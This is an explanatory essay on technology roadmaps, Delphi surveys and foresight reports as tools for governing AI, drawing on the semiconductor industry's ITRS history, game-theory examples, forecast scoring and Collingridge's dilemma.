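# Technology roadmaps and foresight reports as tools for governing AI

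## What foresight reports and technology roadmaps are

A foresight report is a study of how a technology may develop over ten years or more, written to inform current decisions. A technology roadmap is a dated sequence of technical goals, with the steps and resources needed to reach each one. Governments, academies, research communities and companies publish both, and since about 2016 many of these documents have dealt with artificial intelligence.

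These methods are older than the interest in AI. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, developed the expert survey known as Delphi in the 1950s. Shell and other large companies adopted RAND's methods for planning, and governments followed, according to *Technology Foresight for Public Funding of Innovation* (Dannemand Andersen, Bevolo, Ilevbare and colleagues, 2023), a handbook for the European Commission. American aerospace firms and NASA developed roadmaps in the 1960s and 1970s, and their use spread after Motorola and the US semiconductor industry adopted them. This work differs from ordinary policy analysis mostly in its horizon, the number of years between when a forecast is made and the date it covers. *Technology Foresight and Technology Assessment for Sustainable Development* (Plekhanov and Lim, 2025), a study for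 the UN's trade and development body, puts the typical horizon of technology foresight at more than ten years, well beyond what policymakers normally consider.

### Five kinds of document

People use "forecast", "foresight" and "roadmap" almost interchangeably, which makes it hard to tell when one of these documents has failed. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) offers a way to sort them by whether the reader wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, call the corresponding ways of thinking predictive, explorative and normative.

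To see how these kinds of document differ, suppose that five documents all print the year 2036 next to the same invented goal, "a robot cooks a simple meal in a kitchen it has never seen".

In a forecast, a date such as 2036 is a prediction, perhaps with a probability attached, such as a 60 per cent chance that the event happens by the end of that year. A single claim of this kind is hard to score because either outcome is consistent with it, but about sixty out of a hundred claims made at 60 per cent should come true. The meaning of "forecasting" has changed over time. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used it for mapping out possible futures and used "predicting" for describing a single one. They also identified a problem that persists, the self-fulfilling forecast, which comes true, or comes true sooner, because people act on it.

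In a Delphi survey, a predicted date such as 2036 is the median of the answers from a panel of experts. Evaluators usually score these predictions by their realisation rate, the share of items later judged to have come about fully or partly. Sponsors often also ask how important each item is and which policies would help, so some of the results are prescriptive.

A technology roadmap prescribes steps toward a goal, and its dates are targets that planners choose. *Introduction to technology roadmapping*, an account of how the American chip industry planned its research, describes a roadmap as common performance targets, the alternatives and milestones for meeting them, and a common path for research and development. A missed date counts against a roadmap, but it matters more whether its steps were the right ones and whether anybody took them. For example, a roadmap for building a robot by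 2036 would be of no use if the robot arrived on time by a route that nobody had listed, even though forecasters who predicted that date would be right.

A scenario study explores several possible futures. One set in 2036 might include a story in which most kitchens have a robot and another in which a run of accidents has ended sales. Each scenario describes its future in detail, without the claim that it is the likely one. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) argues that people who prepare only for the future they expect are likely to be caught out. A scenario is therefore judged by whether it exposed a weakness in somebody's plans, even if the events in it never happen. Dannemand Andersen and colleagues describe a procedure called stress testing, in which an organisation tries its strategy against several scenarios in turn. This is a much weaker test than checking a prediction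 against its date, and a poor set of scenarios can escape blame for years. Use of the term "scenario" also varies. *Scenario types and techniques* includes predictive studies, while conceding that some of the field's founders would have refused to do so.

In a government plan with targets, a ministry commits to having the robots in care homes by 2036 and names a budget and a responsible agency. The plan prescribes what should be done, which a roadmap has no authority to do. O'Sullivan, Phaal and Featherston (2021), in *Agile Roadmapping*, insist on keeping the evidence on a roadmap separate from any strategic plan that officials later make with it, partly because the public bodies that use a national roadmap are often not the ones that commissioned it. Evaluators can check a plan both for whether the government did what it promised and for whether the promised result followed.

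### How a Delphi survey works

In a Delphi survey, experts answer a questionnaire in repeated rounds and see the group's earlier answers before they answer again. They remain anonymous to one another, so a persuasive or eminent member cannot dominate the group.

The organisers start by writing topics, which are short statements of what might happen. For South Korea's sixth national exercise, which looked ahead to 2045, they chose 241 future technologies. They also recruit a panel, commonly by asking a few experts to nominate others. Experts tend to be too optimistic, so Dannemand Andersen and colleagues recommend including people from different backgrounds to partly offset this.

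In the first round, each expert gives a year for each topic. Say nine experts answer the question about the cooking robot with 2029, 2031, 2032, 2035, 2038, 2041, 2045, 2052 and 2070. The median, with as many answers before it as after it, is 2038. The quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers, are 2032 and 2045. The middle half of the answers therefore spans thirteen years.

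The organisers send these figures back to the panel, sometimes with the reasons outlying respondents gave, and ask everyone to answer again. This time the years are 2031, 2033, 2034, 2035, 2036, 2038, 2041, 2045 and 2070. The median has moved to 2036, the quartiles are 2034 and 2041, and the span between the quartiles has shrunk to seven years. The organisers publish 2036 as the year of realisation.

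Japan's national surveys, which began in 1971, follow this two-round pattern and publish the median year (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*). Yokoo also points out that a median can hide a minority with better foresight than the rest. In the invented panel, one expert answered 2070 throughout, but every published figure would be the same if she had answered 2046.

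Agreement within a panel is weak evidence that the panel is right. In a RAND trial, Gordon and Helmer gave six panels four questionnaires each, about two months apart, and received an average of between fourteen and fifteen replies per panel in each round. One panel estimated when drugs for changing a person's personality would be widely accepted. Its median estimate moved from 2050 to 2000 to 1983 over three successive rounds, while the gap between the quartiles narrowed from 66 years to 53 and then to 20. The panel ended in fair agreement on a date 67 years earlier than its first estimate. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the item between rounds, and the panel's membership had changed, so they could only guess at what caused the narrowing.

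Dropout also complicates large surveys. In the Korean exercise, 2,147 experts answered the first round and 1,617 answered the second, a loss of about a quarter. Some of the convergence between rounds in such surveys may come from which experts stayed.

### How a roadmap works backwards from its goal

Dannemand Andersen and colleagues reduce a roadmap to three questions: where the planners are now, where they want to go and how they can get there. Planners have to decide where they want to go before they can say much about how to get there. In the process described by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, planners first choose the product and define its critical requirements, with a target for each. Next, they identify the technology areas involved and set targets for those too. They then list the alternative technologies with their timelines and recommend which to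 pursue.

Suppose a consortium wants the cooking robot on sale in 2036. It fixes the requirement at ten ordinary dishes, with 99 attempts in 100 free of spoiled food and injury. Its present machine manages 60 in 100, and only in the kitchen where it trained. The consortium now works back across that gap:

- Sale in 2036 requires a two-year trial in real homes, which must start in 2034.
- The trial requires a safety standard and a hand that tolerates boiling water, both ready by 2033.
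- The standard takes three years to write and presupposes an agreed test in unfamiliar kitchens, which must exist by 2030.
- The hand takes six years to develop, so work on it must start in 2027.

The last line is the practical message because it shows what the consortium needs to fund next year. If the hand needed ten years, the same calculation would give a start date of 2023, which has already passed, so the consortium would have to postpone the goal, lower the requirement or find another hand.

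Planners usually draw a roadmap as a chart with time running from left to right. O'Sullivan and colleagues describe three layers, with the purposes and trends that justify the work at the top, the products or systems in the middle, and the technology, skills and money at the bottom. NASA's roadmaps, first drafted in 2010, covered fourteen technology areas over twenty years. For each mission, NASA compared the state of the art with the performance the mission would need, then listed candidate technologies to close the gap, with suggested start dates. It used the results in its investment plan.

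This assumes that planners can name the missing steps. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, looked at roadmaps for the neighbouring field of robotics and rarely found an explanation of their methods. Their milestones at five, ten and fifteen years were mostly qualitative and seemed to rest on intuition. Brundage knew of no detailed, explicit roadmap for AI itself. He thought that a plausible order in which tasks become easy to automate could help policymakers even without dates, which is a more modest and perhaps safer use of the method.

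### The main documents about AI

Governments, researchers and companies have published strategies, roadmaps, surveys and scenarios about AI. In 2016 a Stanford panel described AI in a typical American city in 2030, and the US government issued a research strategy that it has since revised twice. In 2017 Japan's Strategic Council for AI Technology published a strategy with a phased roadmap, China's State Council set targets for 2030, and Katja Grace and colleagues released a large survey of AI researchers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In 2019 two American bodies, the Computing Community Consortium and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published a twenty-year research roadmap, and Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) completed its eleventh national foresight exercise. Britain published a ten-year strategy in 2021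 and a set of scenarios from its Government Office for Science in 2023. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of very fast progress, and OpenAI announced dates for automating its own research.

| Document | Author | Year | Horizon | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* | Stanford panel | 2016 | 14 years | Forecast, mostly qualitative |
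| National AI research strategy | US government | 2016 | No end date | Government plan without dated capability targets |
| AI Technology Strategy | Japan's Strategic Council for AI Technology | 2017 | About 13 years | Government plan containing a roadmap |
| New Generation AI Development Plan | China's State Council | 2017 | 13 years | Government plan with targets |
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | Grace and colleagues | 2017 | Open | Forecast from a one-round survey |
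| *20-Year Community Roadmap* | Computing Community Consortium and AAAI | 2019 | 20 years | Technology roadmap |
| Eleventh foresight exercise | NISTEP | 2019 | About 30 years | Delphi survey of all science, AI included |
| National AI Strategy | UK government | 2021 | 10 years | Government plan |
| *Future Risks of Frontier AI* | UK Government Office for Science | 2023 | 7 years | Scenario study |
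| *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo and colleagues | 2025 | About 3 years | Scenario, offered as a best guess |
| Research automation goals | OpenAI | 2025 | Under 3 years | Company targets |

The labels are approximate. *AI 2027*, for example, is written as a scenario but is also largely meant as a forecast. In this selection, the dated documents from before 2020 look 13 to 30 years ahead, while those from 2023 onwards look seven years ahead or less. Strictly, the last three are too short-range to count as foresight reports, but people write and read them for the same purpose.

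The gap Brundage identified has only partly closed. The 2019 American roadmap sets intermediate milestones at five, ten and fifteen years, the same intervals he found in robotics. OpenAI's announcement falls well short of a roadmap because it gives only a final goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and one intermediate milestone, an automated research "intern" by September 2026.

### Four views of what they can do

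Disagreement about the use of such documents in governing AI comes down to four positions:

- A shared roadmap can steer a technology, because firms, funders and universities that agree on dated goals will invest in the same missing steps.
- Long-range foresight is too weak to govern by, because experts cannot say what a fast-moving technology will do ten or twenty years on.
- Optimistic roadmaps speed up and normalise AI development, because they make one future look settled and turn falling behind into the main worry.
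- Foresight should prepare governments for several futures, because a policy that holds up in all of them does not depend on anyone's guess about the date.

The record on accuracy matters most to the sceptics' position, though a poor record would also strengthen the case for preparing for several futures. It would do less damage to believers in steering, who can reply that whether people follow a roadmap matters more than whether its dates are correct. Their case depends mainly on whether publishing roadmaps changed budgets and policies. Critics of optimistic roadmaps also need evidence of such changes, since a document that nobody acts on cannot speed anything up.

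The two camps disagree about what this influence is good for. Much of the disagreement depends on whether safety milestones receive the same deadlines and money as capability milestones. Safety milestones are stated goals for testing, safeguards or understanding of AI systems by a given date, and capability milestones are stated goals for what the systems will be able to do. Advocates of planning for several futures also need to show that governments that commission scenarios go on to name triggers, and then act when one occurs. A trigger is an observable event announced in advance as the signal for a stated action.

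## The case that a shared roadmap can steer a technology

The best evidence that a roadmap can steer a technology comes from chipmakers. Between 1992 and 2015 they drew up successive editions of a shared plan, each listing what their machines, materials and designs would have to achieve over the next fifteen years. In the plan's first decade, the most advanced firms met its targets early.

### From Moore's observation to an industry roadmap

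In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, plotted the number of components on a chip and found it was doubling every year. To argue that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap, he extended the curve by ten years, from about 60 components to about 64,000. In the 1997 interview *Gordon E. Moore*, he told Gibbs that he had no feeling at the time for how precise the extrapolation was. In 1975 he lowered the rate to a doubling every two years. People came to call the trend Moore's law.

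Flamm (2009) writes in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* that chip companies planned around the trend long before anyone wrote a roadmap. Each company kept to the schedule, which did not necessarily maximise its profit, because it expected its competitors to do the same.

Formal roadmaps grew out of alarm about Japanese competition. In 1987 a Pentagon advisory board reported that American chip makers were losing ground fast, and the US government agreed to pay half the cost of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American firms with a budget of $200 million a year. Its planners held workshops on topics from robotics to lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon, and based the consortium's first five-year plan on the results. Spencer and Seidel (2004), who both worked at SEMATECH, tell this history in *International Technology Roadmaps*. In 1991 a federal committee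 asked nearly 100 specialists whether the industry could get about one generation ahead of its expected progress by 2000. They thought it could, although people in the industry doubted that the extra speed would be profitable. The committee then handed the work to the Semiconductor Industry Association, which put Moore in charge of its technology committee.

Moore chaired the workshop in Texas in November 1992 that produced the first full roadmap. About 200 people from industry, government and universities set out the needs of five generations of chips, up to 2007. For the 1994 edition, the organisers assumed that chip complexity would keep rising fourfold every three years, or doubling every 18 months, which was faster than Moore's own revised rate. Many experts challenged this, but nobody could agree on a slower rate, so the old trend stayed as the baseline.

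In 1998, industry associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined the American roadmap effort, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, or ITRS. For the 2001 edition, 839 experts volunteered. More than half came from chip makers, and most of the others came from equipment suppliers, universities and research institutes.

### How the tables turned gaps into research plans

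The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001) consisted largely of tables, with years across the top and a technical requirement in each row. One row gave the required half-pitch of memory chips, which is half the distance from one printed line to the next. The required half-pitch fell from 130 nanometres in 2001 to 65 in 2007 and 22 in 2016.

The colour of a cell showed how close the industry was to meeting the requirement. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow that they knew of one, and red that nobody knew how to meet the requirement. The mass of red cells became known as the "Red Brick Wall". In 1999 the roadmap projected that the industry would reach the wall by 2005, and two years later that it might do so as early as 2003. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) defines a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars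 in research and development.

By 2001, for example, manufacturers had thinned the insulating layer inside transistors to less than two nanometres, and at that thickness it leaked too much current for many battery-powered devices. The roadmap estimated that low-power chips might need a different insulating material by around 2005. A chemicals company could learn from the roadmap what to work on, when customers would want it and which other changes would arrive at the same time.

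The roadmap listed possible solutions only as examples, to avoid narrowing the research. The rows of its tables were linked, so if one of the main targets moved a year earlier, the requirements that depended on it moved too unless a working group objected. The roadmap also warned that treating every number as certain to happen would be "a serious mistake". Some of the numbers were ambitions, because the central committee set its headline targets partly to counteract the specialist groups' caution.

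Funders acted on the gaps the roadmap identified. Spencer and Seidel report that the US government used it to help set priorities for chip research, and that SEMATECH adopted it as a strategic plan and organised its programmes to match. The 1992 exercise found an imbalance between spending on fabrication and spending on design, testing and packaging, and SEMATECH's board ordered new work on the neglected areas the following year. The roadmap cost about $1 million a year, very little compared with the budgets it influenced. Spencer and Seidel concede that any roadmap is out of date as soon as it is finished, which is why the industry kept revising this one.

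### Why a shared date can bring itself about

By 1997 Moore thought his trend had "in one respect" become "a self-fulfilling prophecy." He told Gibbs this was because companies knew they had to keep up with it to remain competitive, and worked to do so. Communications of the ACM gives the same explanation, that firms feared losing business if they fell behind. Competition can make such a forecast come true without a roadmap, as long as everyone believes in the trend.

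A roadmap also coordinates firms that depend on one another. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, chemicals and measuring instruments at about the same time. Different companies make these products, and each product is nearly worthless until the others are ready.

Suppose that two suppliers each pay 4 to develop a part, and each gains 10 only if both parts are ready in the same year. If each supplier picks one of four possible years at random, they have a 0.25 chance of matching. Each would then lose 1.5 on average (10 × 0.25 − 4 = −1.5), so neither should start. Now suppose that a roadmap names one of the four years, and that both suppliers are ready in that year with probability 0.9. Each would then make a profit of 5 on average (10 × 0.9 − 4 = 5).

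The engineering is the same in both cases, and only the suppliers' expectations of each other have changed. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Neither supplier gains by choosing another year, because its part would almost certainly have nothing to match it, so both keep to the date without a contract or a penalty. Any of the four years would work if both firms can meet it, so the date does not need to be an especially good forecast. Development is profitable as long as the chance of a match is above 0.4.

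Customers can strengthen the effect. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025) says that people in almost every field write more complex algorithms and rely on Moore's law to make them affordable. Their software creates demand for the faster chips they expected, which helps chipmakers recover their investment.

### How much of the progress the roadmap caused

Chip makers had kept up exponential growth for 27 years before the 1992 workshop, so the roadmap cannot have started it. It is also uncertain how much Moore's prediction drove that growth. Van Gerven, in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, asks whether the falling cost of chips was inevitable, and quotes Moore's later view that his law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

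A change in the pace of innovation is better evidence that a roadmap can steer a technology than a long trend is. From 1992, SEMATECH aimed to shorten the interval between generations of manufacturing technology from three years to two. The 1994 roadmap still showed intervals of about three years, but the next generation arrived a year early, and the 1997 edition used a two-year interval for future generations. Flamm concludes that coordination through the roadmap appears to have altered the pace of innovation. The document itself may deserve less credit, though, because the faster dates were published only after SEMATECH had set its target and worked with suppliers, and after the industry had begun to speed up.

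Flamm also estimated how much the faster cycle contributed to the fall in quality-adjusted microprocessor prices in the late 1990s. Cheaper manufacturing explained about half of the fall, and the move to two-year intervals explained between a sixth and a third of that half, or 8 to 17 per cent of the whole. He considers this an underestimate, since smaller features also make chips faster. But the estimate includes the effect of the faster cycle whatever its cause, and stronger global competition was also pushing firms to speed up.

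His price tables give a further reason for doubt, because something other than the roadmap was clearly also making chips cheaper. Prices of thyristors and rectifiers, simple power components that gain little from finer printing, fell by less than 1 per cent a year from 1991 to 1995 and then by 13 per cent a year from 1995 to 1999. The fall in memory prices sped up from 8 to 48 per cent a year, but Moore told Gibbs in 1997 that they had dropped by 80 per cent in the past year alone, which he put down to the industry's usual cycle of shortage and glut.

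The main sources for this account had a stake in it. Spencer ran SEMATECH, and Flamm was one of the officials behind the US policy of opening it to foreign firms. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a business history that is less flattering about motives, argues that Moore and his associates set up the roadmaps because Intel could keep to its schedule only if other companies developed the materials and equipment it needed. It also argues that skilful management of the roadmaps helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. Officially, the roadmaps ignored such interests, and the title page of the ITRS chapter *More Moore* (2015) disclaims any regard for commercial considerations about individual products. If the history is right, the roadmaps did steer the technology, with much of the direction coming from Intel.

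On this evidence, the roadmap probably moderately sped up an advance that was already under way. That is still a considerable achievement for $1 million a year.

### Why the exercise ended

The trend that the roadmap assumed ran into physical and economic limits. In 2003 and 2004, processors reached limits on power and heat. Their speeds then rose more slowly, and designers began putting several processors on one chip. Waldrop's *The chips are down for Moore's law* (2016), a Nature article published in February, reported that the industry would soon stop pursuing the law. HPCwire's *More Doom and Gloom on Moore's Law…Sort of* (2016), citing the same article, said the forthcoming roadmap would be the first to acknowledge that the end was near. MIT Technology Review reported that the last edition predicted transistors would stop shrinking by 2021 because making them smaller would no longer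 be worth the money. Intel had meanwhile delayed its next generation of chips from 2016 to late 2017.

The industry had also lost its common measure of progress. As early as 2001 the roadmap's tables had separate rows for memory chips and processors, because their dimensions no longer shrank at the same rate. Manufacturers kept using generation names such as "7 nm" long after these had lost any clear connection with the size of a transistor's parts. Fewer firms remained to coordinate. By about 2022 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make logic chips below the 10-nanometre generation at commercial scale, according to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle*, and two other large manufacturers had chosen not to try. Three rivals with their own suppliers and plans probably had less use for a joint timetable than the wider industry of the 1990s.

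The IEEE, an engineers' association, took over with a broader document, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems. Its chairman wrote the editorial *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (Gargini, 2023) for that year's edition. The research centre imec has also issued its own roadmap, which runs to 2039 (PC Gamer, *New chip industry roadmap predicts true 10 nm silicon won't arrive until 2039*).

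### When one firm gains by breaking the date

The two suppliers in the coordination game wanted the same thing and only had to agree on when. AI developers may be in a different position when deciding whether to finish testing a system before releasing it. Suppose two rival developers each have a system nearly ready, and each can delay for safety tests or release at once. The table shows the payoff to one of them, and the other faces the same choice.

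| | Rival delays | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm delays** | 6 | 0 |
| **Firm releases** | 9 | 2 |

Both would rather get 6 each than 2 each. Yet the firm does better by releasing whatever the rival does, since it gets 9 instead of 6 if the rival doesn't release and 2 instead of 0 if the rival does. The rival reasons in the same way, so both release and end up with 2. This kind of conflict of interest is known as a prisoner's dilemma.

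Suppose the two firms now publish a roadmap with an agreed date before which neither will release. As in the earlier game, each believes there is a 0.9 probability that the other will keep to it. A firm that waits has an expected payoff of 6 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 5.4, and a firm that breaks the agreement has one of 9 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 8.3, so releasing early is still the better choice. Trust slightly increases the incentive to do so, because the advantage of releasing early is 2 against a rival sure to release and 3 against one sure to wait.

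A penalty of more than 3 for early release would change the answer, and a long relationship between the firms might too. If each firm would punish a breach by never waiting again, and the chance of facing the same choice again is above three in seven, each firm does better by keeping to the date. A roadmap could help by making breaches easy to see. But it is the threat of losing cooperation that holds the firms to the date, and that threat is weak if one of them expects an early lead to decide the contest.

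The chip industry ran into this problem itself. The two-year cycle was expensive, and people in the industry repeatedly called for a slower one to restore profits. The roadmap that had helped the industry accelerate could not slow it down, even though many firms would have been better off at a slower pace. Successive editions scheduled a return to three-year intervals in their later years, but when those years came closer, firms mostly kept to the faster pace. Flamm explains that a company gains no advantage by slowing down if the others do too, and may lose heavily if they don't.

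Roadmaps solve timing problems between parties who want the same thing. An agreement to hold back against one's own interest also needs some form of enforcement, and voluntary safety commitments face the same difficulty.

### Which of the conditions hold for frontier AI

The chip roadmap was workable because the industry had an agreed measure of progress, a manageable number of firms, common suppliers, and a trend steady enough to project. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, meets some of these conditions.

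AI lacks an agreed measure of progress. In chipmaking, lens makers and chemists could both work out from feature size what they had to achieve, and for years it meant nearly the same thing to both. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that forecasters disagree partly because they define artificial general intelligence differently, and that leading benchmarks often cease to separate the best systems within two years of release. Planners could hardly use such benchmarks to set fifteen-year targets. The length of task that an AI system can complete unaided, which the report recommends tracking, is more promising because it has no built-in maximum. For a roadmap to use it, however, developers and their suppliers would need to adopt it as a common target.

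Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, fewer than the chip makers that contributed to the ITRS, so the group is small enough to share a roadmap. However, they would need legal protection to plan together. A US law of the 1980s gave SEMATECH and other registered research consortia limited immunity from antitrust action, but companies that agreed on when to release competing products could not assume that it protected them.

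AI developers share suppliers, above all for advanced chips. Chips, data centres and electricity have to arrive together, and a roadmap could help with the timing. It would help less with training methods, because each company develops much of this work in secret and does not have to wait for an outside supplier to finish a matching part. A roadmap's influence also depends on who writes it. The people who filled in the ITRS tables worked largely for the companies and laboratories that would act on them. An academic roadmap for AI lacks that connection to the companies, and a target date that one company announces for itself is not a shared plan.

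The inputs to AI come closest to following a steady trend. Sarma and colleagues regard trends in computing power as informative and point to regularities in how performance improves with scale. It is much less clear what those inputs will enable. Between two surveys held a year apart, researchers' median estimate of when machines would outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier.

For safety work, whether the obstacle is timing or conflicting interests matters more than how many conditions are met. Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to measure how much of their own research AI systems now carry out, in standard formats that would let them share the results. Agreeing on a format by a certain year is a coordination problem, and a roadmap could well solve it. Getting companies to report the figures is harder. Sarma and colleagues expect each company to hesitate to develop or share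 them alone, because of competition and because regulators or the public might react badly.

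## The case that long-range foresight is too weak to govern by

Chip makers could coordinate around a date that was only roughly right, but a government deciding now how to prepare for AI in 2056 depends much more on an accurate forecast. Sceptics argue that nobody has shown long-range forecasts to be reliable, and that a technology's effects cannot be known when it is easiest to change. They also suspect that many foresight reports are written to defend decisions officials have already made.

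### Why past forecasts teach so little

Luke Muehlhauser of the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy wanted to know how much to rely on forecasts of ten years or more. A proper experiment would take at least ten years, so he looked for old forecasts that researchers had already scored. He found a few studies and commissioned another, published in 2018. He concluded that it was hard to learn much from any of them, and listed seven obstacles.

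Vague wording is the most obvious obstacle to checking old forecasts. A forecast from 1980 put the world's population at 6.35 billion in 2000, which anyone can compare with later estimates. But forecasters in 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate these had to be. They also expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Whether the early internet counts depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

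Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. In 1967 forecasters expected about 232 million Americans aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers scoring this forecast found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

Most of the old forecasts also lacked probabilities, which makes it hard to tell how well forecasters judged their own knowledge. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time was well calibrated if she claimed 50 per cent confidence, but overconfident if she claimed 90. Muehlhauser usually could not compare the forecasts with a baseline either, such as a straight-line projection of the existing trend. Without a baseline, a forecaster can look skilled just by answering easy questions.

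The other obstacles come from how sponsors set up the exercises. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate because sponsors rarely planned to check the results. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent studies he had seen went back to score them. Very few studies had a design that could show whether a better record came from the method or the people using it. It was also unclear how far results on one kind of question would apply to another. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems, but the results he published in 2005 mostly covered political and economic questions up to five years ahead. He and his colleagues published further evidence on longer horizons in 2023.

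None of this shows that long-range forecasts are usually wrong. Muehlhauser found a smaller decline in expert accuracy in Tetlock's 2005 figures than he had expected, although Tetlock is often cited for the claim that accuracy falls towards chance within five years. Muehlhauser's review supports the sceptics in a more limited way, because a ministry that bases a thirty-year plan on a forecast needs some idea of how wrong it might be, and nobody knows how accurate most past forecasting exercises were.

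### How a hit rate can mislead

Suppose a ministry publishes 100 topics about AI and 70 of them come true by the stated date, a realisation rate of 70 per cent. Suppose also that two panels had given probabilities for the same topics. Panel A gave every topic 70 per cent. Panel B gave 90 per cent to each of the 70 that came true and 20 per cent to each of the 30 that did not. The realisation rate is the same for both panels, although panel B clearly knew much more.

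The Brier score reflects the difference. An evaluator counts each event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts this from the panel's probability, squares the result and averages the squares over all the topics. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1.

| | Realisation rate | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 70% | (70 × 0.3² + 30 × 0.7²) ÷ 100 | 0.21 |
| Panel B | 70% | (70 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.2²) ÷ 100 | 0.019 |

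A person with no opinion who answered 50 per cent to every question would score 0.25, only slightly worse than panel A. Panel A's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that events it rated at 70 per cent happened 70 per cent of the time, but they did not separate the likely developments from the unlikely ones. If the ministry could afford to prepare for only 50 of the 100 developments, panel A's answers would give it no basis for choosing, and on average 15 of its 50 choices would be wasted. With panel B's answers, it could choose 50 developments rated at 90 per cent and waste none.

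The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she claims to be certain. But the score still has to be compared with a baseline. If the ministry added 100 topics that nobody doubted, and panel A correctly rated them all at 100 per cent, its Brier score would halve to 0.105 and the realisation rate would rise to 85 per cent, even though the panel had learned nothing new about the original topics.

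A realisation rate also depends on what evaluators count as success. Washida and Yahata (2020), in *Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios*, explain that evaluators of Delphi topics generally check whether a company or research institution has introduced the technology, however few people use it. In 1991 Japan's Economic Planning Agency forecast that, if a breakthrough came, the domestic market for personal mobile communication would be about $2 billion in 2000. It had already reached about $10 billion in 1999. Evaluators would have counted a forecast that such phones would go on sale as a success, but officials planning for the phones' effects on society needed to know how many people would have one.

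### Collingridge's dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge raised an objection that better scoring would not answer. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

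A technology becomes harder to change as it spreads, partly because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on it, as Liebert and Schmidt (2010) explain in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*. It also acquires owners, workers and customers with an interest in keeping it.

Suppose a Delphi panel correctly predicts that the invented cooking robot will arrive in 2036. Care homes buy it, dismiss their cooks and rebuild their kitchens around it. In 2045 researchers discover that residents eat less when no person prepares the food. Designers might have dealt with this cheaply in 2030, but the homes now have kitchens built for the robot and few trained cooks to hire. The panel's accurate date would not have helped, because the organisers did not ask what people would do with the robot.

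The same could happen with a thirty-year report on AI. It might date every capability correctly and still leave officials unsure what to regulate, since many harms depend on how people use the systems and reorganise their work around them. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), an expert survey on European AI policy, argues that the dilemma is nowhere more apparent than in AI, because the risks are hard to forecast until companies deploy systems at scale. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds that developers keep deploying AI in critical infrastructure, where people may recognise the consequences only after significant harm. Even a correct warning could come too late, because legislators are slow. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) connects the dilemma to the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions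 to keep up with technological change.

Liebert and Schmidt point out that Collingridge was not very specific about what counts as "early" or "late". This matters for AI because a single report covers chatbots that millions of people already use and systems that nobody has built. The report might come too late to change the chatbots easily and too early to know what the future systems will do.

His own solution was to make mistakes easier to correct. According to Genus and Stirling, he advised keeping several technical options open and preferring technologies with low fixed costs and errors that people can find and fix quickly. He accepted that this would sometimes mean giving up economies of scale. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) takes a similar approach to AI regulation. It recommends provisional rules that regulators can change as they observe the results, in place of an "illusion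 of comprehensive foresight".

This advice is sensible but hard to apply to frontier AI. Developers rely on expensive data centres and specialised chips, and Collingridge associated high capital costs and specialised infrastructure with technologies that are hard to correct. Learning from mistakes also requires that people survive them and can reverse the damage. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, similarly argues that regulators usually act late on pollution and then catch up, which counts as success only if nature has not suddenly collapsed in the meantime.

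The article is otherwise fairly optimistic about society's ability to manage the dilemma. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways, so regulators can understand the pollution from a new factory without understanding everything about its products. Even nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the strongest example of his dilemma, has caused far fewer deaths than many people feared in the 1970s. The article attributes this partly to layers of backup safety equipment and the small number of sites, run by competent organisations.

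AI fits this reassuring history only in part. The electricity demand of data centres is a familiar kind of problem, and a long-range report could be useful on it without predicting what the models will do. But the article also finds that risks are harder to manage when they depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, or come from diffuse and weakly defined capabilities. Much of the concern about AI involves such risks.

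### Forecasts as justification

Finally, sceptics argue that a sponsor's motives can bias a report. A ministry that has already chosen its research programme may want a report that explains the choice to the public, which gives its writers a reason to make the chosen technologies look promising.

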